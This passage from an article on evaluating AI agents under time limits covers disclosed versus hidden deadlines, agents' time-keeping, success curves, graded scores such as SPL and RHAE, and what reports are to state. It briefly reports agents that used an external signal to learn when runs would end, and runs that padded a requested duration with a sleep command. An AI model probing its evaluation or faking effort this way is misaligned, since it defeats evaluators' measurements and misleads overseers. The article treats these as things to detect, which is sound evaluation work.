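The aircraft task allows twelve test flights, and Opus used all of them under every limit. It made the last flight after a median of 79 minutes with an eight-hour limit and 51 minutes with a four-hour limit, so it had more time to improve the design between flights when the limit was longer. It then usually submitted within 20 minutes, often with hours left. With a stated limit of sixteen hours, it worked for an average of 8.9 hours instead of 2.5 and scored 10.8 points more (2.1 to 19.3).

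By contrast, GLM-5.3 worked on the same aircraft task for about 1.6 hours whether the stated limit was eight hours or sixteen. Its average reward over 24 runs at each limit was 0.153 with eight hours and 0.149 with sixteen. The similar working times are better evidence that the model did not respond to the limit than the similar rewards are, because both rewards are below the 0.227 that the unchanged starting design earns, and a model that struggles to improve the design at all has little to gain from better pacing.

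Every run in OWE-Bench had a stated limit, so the experiments do not show how Opus would behave without one.

### One long run or two short ones

An agent's user might prefer to split a fixed amount of time between two attempts and keep the better one. Cole and colleagues tested this on five tasks with Opus 5.5 and Sol, using 1,440 runs. They compared one run at the full limit with two runs at half the limit each, submitting whichever scored better on the test cases available to the agent.

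The full-length run scored 5.7 points higher on average than the run chosen from two half-length ones (95% interval 4.2 to 7.2). A single half-length run scored 9.7 points less than a full-length one, and choosing between two recovered only 4.0 of those points. Even a perfect choice, made with the hidden grades, would have left the half-length runs 3.4 points behind. The full-length run led by 13 points on training a language model and by 7 to 8 on designing buildings and aircraft. The methods tied on the other two tasks.

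One long run is therefore the better default for open-ended engineering work. However, the experiment did not test three or more shorter runs, and several attempts might work better on a task with a high risk of an early, unrecoverable mistake. Halving the limit to fit in twice as many runs also changes what the evaluation measures, because the agents then plan for less time.

Adding time after a run has finished does not replace setting a longer limit from the start. On two of the five tasks, the researchers gave 192 finished solutions to new runs, which had one more hour to improve them. The average gain was half a point (−1.0 to 2.0). The new runs did not have the earlier runs' notes or history, so lost context, as well as diminishing returns, may explain the small gain.

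### How well agents keep time

An agent can plan around a limit only if it can tell how much time has passed. *AgentTime* tested whether three agents could do this by asking them to work on each of its 222 tasks for a set period, with three different periods per task. In about 660 runs per agent, GPT-6 Astra ended 63% within 5% of the requested time, GPT-5.6 Sol 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 4%.

When asked to work 16 times as long, Astra worked 12.1 times as long, Sol 5.0 times and Fable 5.1 only 1.9 times. Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task needed, but on open-ended work the same increase made it work roughly 8 times as long. This fits the OWE-Bench results for the newer Fable 5.2, since those tasks are also open-ended.

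Each agent's score was the same at the shortest and longest requested times on nearly two thirds of tasks, and higher at the longest on about a quarter. The stated limit is therefore less likely to have a large effect on tasks with a definite answer than on engineering designs that can always be improved.

Asking an agent to work for a set time is different from giving it a time limit, because the agent can fill the time by waiting. Among 158 Astra runs with usable timestamps, 14 appeared to finish the task and then ran a sleep command. An evaluator who wants to set a limit should write "you have up to two hours" rather than "work for two hours".

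Agents are worse at predicting how long they will need. In separate runs without a requested time, Astra's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9, Sol's by 3.8 and Fable 5.1's by 2.6, and most were too high. An agent that overestimates the time it needs may reject a good plan because it seems too long for the limit.

Earlier tests used ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted 99 minutes on average and took 85, while GPT-5.5 predicted 72 and took 17.5. Each model predicted similar times for short and long tasks, so the accuracy of Opus's average was largely luck. Agents received the request for a prediction in the same prompt as the task, which may have affected how long they worked. In the later tests on 222 tasks, predictions increased roughly in proportion to actual runtimes, so the older pattern may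 not hold for current agents.

Agents can accurately estimate how much time they have spent as long as they can see timestamps. For 23 finished tasks, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of only 1.07 when it had its full record, but by 5.4 after the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues. Most of that larger error came from short questions, but Astra's and Fable 5.1's estimates also got much worse. An evaluator who states a limit should also give the agent a clock.

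AgentTime covers three agents from two companies, with one run for each combination of task and requested time. It uses a single wording for the request, which may affect the results.

### Stating the limit once or counting down

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) compared several ways of presenting a deadline. Two copies of a model had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate a job contract. Each message used up time in proportion to its length, and the agents had no clock.

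When the instructions stated only the total time, GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations. When every message also showed the seconds remaining, it reached a deal in 97 of 300. The model could negotiate, since it reached a deal in at least 98% of negotiations when the limit was a number of turns. The offers were about equally good with and without the countdown, but the agents accepted them more often when they could see the time.

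For the same model, a repeated reminder to act with urgency led to more deals than a countdown, although it did not state the time left. In a later batch, instructing the agents to estimate the elapsed time raised the deal rate from 1.7% to 35.7%, compared with 23.7% for the countdown. The same instruction did not help GPT-5-mini, which closed 14.3% of deals with it and 16.3% without.

These models are old, and many current agents can check the time with a command, so the effects may now be smaller. But the results are a good reason to use the same wording and the same clock for every agent in a comparison. The clock should also count time the same way the limit does. If the harness counts only active time but the agent's clock shows wall-clock time, a ten-minute wait in a queue will make the agent's remaining time appear ten minutes shorter than it is.

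### Training under time pressure

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (*Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, 2026) found that a model can learn to pace itself. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B on versions of Snake and Frogger, a game about crossing traffic. As in the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, the games advanced each time the model generated a set number of tokens. That number started at 1,600 and gradually fell during training. The model also saw each new position while it was still reasoning.

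The researchers compared this method with two others. One trained the model in paused games, and the other capped its reasoning so that it always moved before the next update. The table shows the share of games won on a Frogger task that none of the models had trained on, in which the player must cross the road and return to the start.

| Tokens between updates | Trained in paused games | Trained with capped reasoning | Trained with increasing time pressure |
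|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 49.2% | 97.2% | 94.6% |
| 200 | 8.0% | 27.8% | 91.8% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 27.3% | 88.3% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 24.2% | 69.3% |

The model trained in paused games lost only because cars hit it while it was still reasoning. The model with capped reasoning always moved in time, but often into a car. The third model could spend several updates on a difficult decision and act quickly when waiting was dangerous.

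The methods differ in more than pacing, because only the third showed the model new positions while it was reasoning. In Snake, Schneider and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time. With 100 tokens between updates, gradually increasing the time pressure raised the average reward from 0.57 to 0.90 on the training tasks and from 0.56 to 0.73 on a new task. With 50 tokens, it raised the reward on the new task only from 0.57 to 0.60.

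The experiment covers one small model and two simple games, with time measured in tokens, so it does not establish that the same training would help an agent manage an eight-hour project. But it suggests that a developer could raise a model's score under a stated deadline without improving what the model can do with unlimited time.

### Choosing what to disclose

An agent that knows its limit can avoid a plan that would take too long and save a working version before attempting a risky improvement. Its score therefore depends on how well it plans and paces its work, as well as on its ability and speed. Disclosing the limit is the natural choice for predicting performance in real work, since people usually say when they need a result.

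An undisclosed limit measures how fast the agent is when it works in its usual way, since it cannot anticipate when the harness will stop it. This suits an evaluator who wants to compare agents at many limits, because the probability of eventual success and the distribution of completion times do not depend on the cutoff. However, it is harsh on agents that assemble their solution only at the end, especially if the harness gives no credit for unfinished work.

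The limit also has to stay hidden. *AgentTime* cites a public investigation of agents that used an external signal to find out when their runs would end. These agents are believed to come from internal OpenAI runs. An evaluator should check the logs for attempts to discover the limit and make sure that configuration files in the environment do not reveal it.

Telling the agent its limit affects whether the evaluator can estimate scores at shorter limits by cutting off recorded runs. If Opus's eight-hour aircraft runs had ended at four hours, 38 of the 48 would have been unchanged. Using them to estimate the four-hour score would probably give a figure that is far too high, because runs with a stated limit of four hours scored 14.3 points lower. On building design and page layout, however, agents' work halfway through a full-length run scored about the same as their final work in a half-length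 run. Whether the cutoff method works can therefore depend on the task, even with the same agents.

With enough budget, an evaluator can measure the effect of disclosure by comparing two sets of runs, one with a generous limit that the agent does not know and one with a stated limit, such as one hour. Suppose 30% of the first set and 38% of the second succeed within an hour. If both sets use the same grading rule and the difference is larger than chance variation, knowing the deadline raised the success rate by 8 percentage points.

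Stating a longer limit than the harness enforces is a poor compromise, because the agent will plan work it cannot finish. A short grace period is reasonable, since even agents that keep time well can be slightly late. Astra ran more than 5% over the requested time in 34% of its AgentTime runs, mostly on the shortest requests. OWE-Bench lets an agent finish its current turn, which typically adds 4 to 15 seconds. That makes little difference to a limit of several hours, but 15 seconds is a quarter of a one-minute limit.

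## Reporting results under a time limit

After the runs, the evaluator has a completion time for each success and a record of how each failure ended. The evaluator can report a success rate at one limit, rates at several limits, the full curve of success rate against time limit, the time needed to reach a chosen success rate, or a graded score that falls as runs take longer. Two of these formats can rank the same agents in opposite orders.

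### One limit, several limits, or the whole curve

A success rate at one limit is enough if the rate levels off before that limit, or if the limit is a real deadline. METR mentions that a fixed budget can also keep a benchmark able to distinguish strong agents, which may solve nearly every task without a cap. A cap chosen for that purpose makes the benchmark harder, so the report should not present the result as the most the agents can do.

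If the agents did not know their limit, one set of long runs gives the rates at several shorter limits and also the whole curve, for which McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, give an exact recipe. For run i, let sᵢ be 1 if any submitted answer was correct and 0 otherwise, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens used when the first correct answer arrived. With N runs, the curve at a budget of t tokens is

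S(t) = (1/N) × (sum of sᵢ over all runs with κᵢ ≤ t).

Replacing tokens with completion ratios gives the success curve S(γ).

A curve built this way never falls, because a run keeps its credit after its first correct answer. It therefore overstates the performance of an agent that finds the right answer and then replaces it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback on correctness, success rates fell on most of their benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical questions on which models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. A published curve should therefore include a note on which answer counts.

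### When a score is a lower bound

*More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), argues for reporting success rate as a curve over token budgets. If the success rate is still rising when the evaluation stops, the reported score is a lower bound on what the agent can do. In AISI's suite of narrow cybersecurity tasks, about 8% were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some needed up to 50 million.

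The effect is larger when AISI converts success rates into time horizons. A model's time horizon here is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the strongest models, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Progress also appeared faster at the larger budget, where the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper.

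AISI explains that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a person needs, so a flat token cap stops the longest tasks first. The same reasoning applies to a flat time limit. A limit of γ × T\* reduces this problem because it gives longer tasks more time.

An evaluator still has to decide whether a curve is rising. McFadyen and colleagues measure its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

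g = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2).

The slope is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and the paper treats anything below 1 as weak remaining growth. This test is very strict because a slope of 1 means only 0.3 points per doubling. On Terminal-Bench, each model made 430 runs with feedback and 430 without. Two late successes in either set would put the slope above 1.

By this test, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens. Raising the budget to that level from 7.3 million, the top of the range used in earlier evaluations, added only 1.3 points on average, but this was a 37% increase, and the gain corresponds to about 9 points per tenfold increase. A report should give the slope and the number of late successes so that readers can judge whether a further increase would be worthwhile.

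The way runs ended also shows how much a larger token budget could help. With feedback on correctness, the models succeeded in 65.8% of runs on Terminal-Bench and 68.7% on SWE-Bench Pro, another set of software tasks. But 13.2% of the Terminal-Bench runs ran out of tokens, compared with 0.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. By the bound S ≤ p ≤ S + U, a larger budget could raise the first score to at most 79% and the second to at most 69%. In most of the other failures, the harness stopped the agent because it kept submitting the same answer, so the bound applies only with that rule in place.

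### Time needed for a chosen success rate

The curve also shows the smallest time limit at which an agent reaches a given target. In the invented example, agent A reaches 50% by 1.4 T\*, and agent B reaches it somewhere between 1.5 and 2 T\*. B reaches 80% somewhere between 2 and 3 T\*, and A never reaches it.

This format suits a customer who requires a certain reliability and wants to know how long to wait. It gives no number for an agent that misses the target, so the report should list that agent as "not reached by 3 T\*" instead of leaving it out. METR also notes that the time needed for a fixed score would capture all progress only if new models did the same things faster. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained mainly by solving more tasks and solving them more reliably, while their gains in efficiency were less consistent.

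Evaluators who can say how much success they would trade for a shorter wait can also use the expenditure-adjusted score, which METR describes. This is the score that, with no spending, would be worth as much as the agent's actual score at its best level of spending. Suppose an evaluator would give up c points of success to avoid each additional T\* of waiting. With limits just long enough for all their successes, A is worth 60 − 1.4c and B is worth 85 − 3c. B is better if c is below about 15.6 points, and A is better if it is above. Publishing that threshold is more useful than publishing one adjusted score, because readers differ in how much they mind waiting.

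### Performance profiles

When nobody knows the optimal time, an evaluator can compare each agent with the fastest one tested. Dolan and Moré, in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* (2002), proposed this for programs that solve optimization problems. If solver s takes time t(p, s) on problem p, its performance ratio is

r(p, s) = t(p, s) / (shortest time of any tested solver on p).

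The performance profile ρ(τ) is the share of all problems on which a solver's ratio is at most τ. ρ(1) is the share on which the solver was fastest, and for very large τ, ρ(τ) is the share it solved. Problems the solver failed still count in the total. Dolan and Moré point out that average running times often leave out every problem that any solver failed, which disadvantages the most robust solvers.

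In their case study, the solver LOQO was fastest on about 61% of the problems. SNOPT was fastest less often but solved over 90% once τ exceeded 40. As with success curves, which solver ranks first depends on how much slowness the reader accepts.

A factor of the best solver's time is not a multiple of the true optimum. The two are related by

completion ratio = performance ratio × completion ratio of the fastest solver.

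If the fastest agent took 1.4 T\*, an agent within a factor of 2 of the fastest may have taken as long as 2.8 T\*. A profile can therefore look excellent even when every agent is slow.

The other difference is that a profile depends on which other agents took part, as *A note on using performance and data profiles for training algorithms* (2017) warns. Suppose three agents take the following times, in minutes, on three tasks.

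| Task | Agent X | Agent Y | Agent Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| 3 | 40 | 50 | 20 |

With all three in the comparison, Y is within a factor of 2 of the best time on two tasks and Z on one. If the evaluator removes X, the best time on every task becomes 20 minutes. Y is still within a factor of 2 on two tasks, but Z is now within it on all three tasks, so Z ranks above Y, although neither ran again. If T\* is 10 minutes on each task, a limit of 2 T\* gives Y two successes and Z one, whether or not X is included.

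A profile is still a good choice for comparing a fixed group of agents on tasks without a known optimum. The same note describes data profiles, which show the share of problems solved within a given budget. These do not depend on the other solvers, so they are better suited to results that later agents will have to match. A success curve has the same advantage.

### Scores that fall with slowness

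A graded score gives a fast success more credit than a slow one. The model for many of them comes from robot navigation. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended success weighted by path length, or SPL. If ℓ is the shortest path and p the path the agent took, a successful run earns

ℓ / max(p, ℓ),

a failed run earns 0, and SPL is the average over all runs.

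Path length is a poor substitute for time. According to *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021), the shortest path is not always the fastest, and SPL does not penalize a robot for pausing. An evaluator can replace SPL's actual and shortest path lengths with completion time and T\*, respectively, which makes the credit 1 divided by the completion ratio.

ARC-AGI-3's relative human action efficiency (RHAE) punishes slowness more severely. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a, the ARC Prize Foundation gives the level a score of

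min(1.15, h/a)².

Its description puts the maximum at 115%, but the formula as printed allows 1.15², or 132%. Later levels of a game count more than earlier ones, and a game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

The baseline is the number of actions a typical successful player takes, rather than the fewest possible. Ten members of the public play each game for the first time. For each level, the Foundation ranks those who completed it by number of actions and uses the middle person's count, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number completed it. The count includes actions spent exploring. The ranking excludes people who failed the level, so on hard levels the baseline may come from unusually good players.

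The official leaderboard cuts off a run when the agent has taken five times the human median number of actions on a level. The Foundation considers the effect negligible because a level finished that slowly would earn at most 4%. That is true for the level itself, but an agent has to finish one level to reach the next. Suppose an agent needs six times the human number of actions on the first of five levels and then matches people on the other four. It would score about 94% without the cutoff, but 0 if the cutoff ends the whole game, as the Foundation's wording suggests.

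Collab-Overcooked's progress completeness is much more lenient. If a cook completes all the reference actions in order but takes r times as many actions as the reference, the formula of Sun and colleagues simplifies to

(1 + β²) / (1 + β² × r), with β = 0.95.

The table shows the credit for one successful run under each formula, provided that both cooks have the same ratio and the harness lets them finish. But Collab-Overcooked's own limit of 1.5 T\* would stop most runs before they reached a ratio of 2.

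| Score | At the reference | 1.5 times | 2 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success weighted by path length | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| RHAE, one level | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Progress completeness | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Success with a limit of 2 times the reference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Researchers who compare solvers often use the penalized average runtime, PAR-k, which counts each timeout as k times the limit. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) reports it for k = 1, 2 and 10, with a limit of 300 seconds, and finds the same ranking each time. This check is necessary because the ranking can depend on k. Suppose one agent solves 60% of tasks, taking 0.4 of the limit on average, and another solves 70%, taking 0.8 of the limit. The faster agent scores better (lower) at k = 2, with 1.04 limits per task against 1.16, but worse at k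 = 10, with 4.24 against 3.56.

### What a graded score hides

Anderson and colleagues give an example in which two agents both have an SPL of 0.5. One succeeds in half its runs and always takes the shortest path. The other always succeeds but takes twice as long as necessary. With a limit of 1.5 times the optimum, the first agent succeeds in 50% of runs and the second in none. With a limit of twice the optimum, the second agent succeeds every time.

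The relation between SPL and the success curve explains why this happens. Measured in time, a run with completion ratio r earns 1/r, and

1/r = ∫ from r to ∞ of (1/γ²) dγ.

The run counts as a success at every limit from r upwards, so averaging over all runs gives

SPL = ∫ from 1 to ∞ of S(γ) × (1/γ²) dγ.

SPL is thus a weighted average of the success curve over all possible limits. Half of the weight falls on limits between 1 and 2 T\*, a sixth on limits between 2 and 3 T\*, and the remaining third on longer ones. Squaring the ratio, as RHAE does, puts three quarters of the weight between 1 and 2 T\*. A graded score therefore still involves a choice of time limits, in the form of a fixed mixture that few readers will know.

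The mixture can determine which agent scores higher. Suppose all of agent A's successes take 1.2 T\*, and agent B's three groups of successes take 1.3, 1.8 and 2.5 T\*. The table applies the three formulas to these times, with no credit for failed runs.

| Score | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| SPL formula | 50.0 | 50.5 |
| RHAE formula | 41.7 | 32.1 |
| Progress completeness formula | 54.8 | 63.1 |

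The agents tie under one formula, and each wins under one of the other two. Unlike the three scores, the curve shows that A is better with little time and B is better with a lot.

Partial credit can hide large differences in success rate. On Collab-Overcooked's level 4 tasks, Llama 3.1-70B and GPT-4o had similar progress completeness, at 45.0 and 44.4, but GPT-4o completed 34% of its runs and Llama only 6%. Progress completeness shows how far failed runs got, but it should be reported with the success rate.

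A cap on the credit for speed can also hide how efficient very good agents are. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which the agent writes a program that simulates the game and plans inside it. With Claude Fable 5, the harness raised RHAE on the 25 public games from 58.7% to 99.2%. The agent used 57% as many actions as the human baseline, but an agent that matched the baseline on every level would have scored higher, at 100%.

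Zeng and colleagues also report that the number of games won rose from 14 to 25, so much of the gain came from finishing more games. The agent can try out moves in its own simulation without using any actions, so none of these figures measures how long the agent took.

Graded scores are convenient for tracking many versions of one agent, and they reflect improvements in speed that a success rate at a generous limit would miss. They are most useful when reported with a curve. Anderson and colleagues themselves suggest publishing the success rate as a function of path efficiency alongside SPL.

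### What a report has to state

A reader needs the following information to interpret a success rate under a time limit or to repeat the experiment.

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The clock, and what pauses it | An hour of thinking may use no timesteps but an hour of wall-clock time |
| The source and value of T\* for each task | An error in T\* changes both the limit and every completion ratio |
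| γ and the limit for each task, after rounding | A flat limit or a rounded one gives each task a different real multiple |
| Whether the agent knew the limit and had a clock | If it did, scores at shorter limits need their own runs |
| Any per-step deadline, the default action and the on-time share | A late decision may waste one timestep or end the run |
| How the harness grades timeouts, and how many there were | The number of failed timeouts bounds what more time could add |
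| The provider, serving speed, number of parallel runs and dates | A slow server can turn a success into a timeout |
| The average share of the limit that agents used | Agents that stop early may still respond to a longer stated limit |
| The number of tasks and runs, with confidence intervals | A small lead may be chance |
| Success rates at neighbouring limits | The order of the agents may depend on the limit |

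METR recommends telling agents their budget and how their work will be scored. Agents may adapt to a budget they know, so evaluators who plot a curve of scores against budget should report whether it comes from separate runs at each budget or from cutting off long runs.

OWE-Bench's leaderboard lists each model's score and the share of the time limit it used. Cole and colleagues report that 91% of runs ended with the agent's own final submission. The model Inkling used 8% of its time on average and scored 1.1%, so running out of time cannot explain its low score. GPT-6 Astra used nearly all of its time, so it may not have finished improving its work.

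Confidence intervals should reflect the number of tasks, because repeated runs on one task give little information about how an agent would do on others. Cole and colleagues calculate theirs from the variation between task averages. A report that ranks agents should also give an interval for the difference between them, because their separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is unlikely to be chance. The intervals for Claude Fable 5.2 (46.2% to 63.0%) and Astra (36.5% to 51.9%) overlap, but both models attempted the same tasks, and a task-by-task comparison gives an interval of 3.7 to 17.1 points for Fable's lead.

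Checking neighbouring limits takes little work if the evaluator has recorded completion times. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou and colleagues rescored 6,848 attempts per system at 17 shorter limits. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, system and benchmark, at least one shorter limit kept 99% of the original accuracy, so those evaluations could have stopped somewhat earlier with little loss of accuracy. But the order of models on OWE-Bench changed with the limit, and longer limits on Terminal-Bench nearly closed the gap between two harnesses. At a minimum, a report should give the success rates at half and twice the main limit, or explain why it has no data for them.

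### A model report

A short report on the invented agents A and B might read as follows. The details of the experiment are also invented.

Agents A and B each made five attempts at 200 simulated cooking tasks. The clock counted timesteps and paused while the agents were thinking. An exact planner computed T\* for each task, and the published task list includes all the values. The harness stopped runs at 4 T\*. The agents did not know the limit, and their logs contain no attempts to discover it. There was no per-step deadline, so there was no default action. A run succeeded only if the agent delivered the right dish before the harness stopped the run.

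The table gives success rates with 95% confidence intervals, based on the variation between tasks. The rates at shorter limits come from the same runs.

| Limit | Agent A | Agent B | B's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 T\* | 60% (55 to 65) | 34% (29 to 39) | −26 (−32 to −20) |
| 2 T\* | 60% (55 to 65) | 59.5% (54.5 to 64.5) | −0.5 (−6.5 to 5.5) |
| 3 T\* | 60% (55 to 65) | 85% (81 to 89) | 25 (19 to 31) |
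| 4 T\* | 60% (55 to 65) | 85% (81 to 89) | 25 (19 to 31) |

At 4 T\*, 1% of A's runs and 9% of B's were still unfinished and counted as failures. In the other failed runs, the agent made a wrong dish or gave up. More time could therefore raise A's success rate to at most 61% and B's to at most 94%, although no run succeeded between 3 and 4 T\*. On average, A used 34% of the limit and B used 50%.

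B overtakes A just past 2 T\*, though the difference between them could be due to chance from about 1.9 to 2.2 T\*. Both agents used the same provider during the same week, with four runs at a time. A typical run took 5 minutes of real time for A and 14 for B, but the limit did not count real time. A is the better choice for dishes due within 1.5 T\*, and B is better for dishes that can take 3 T\*.
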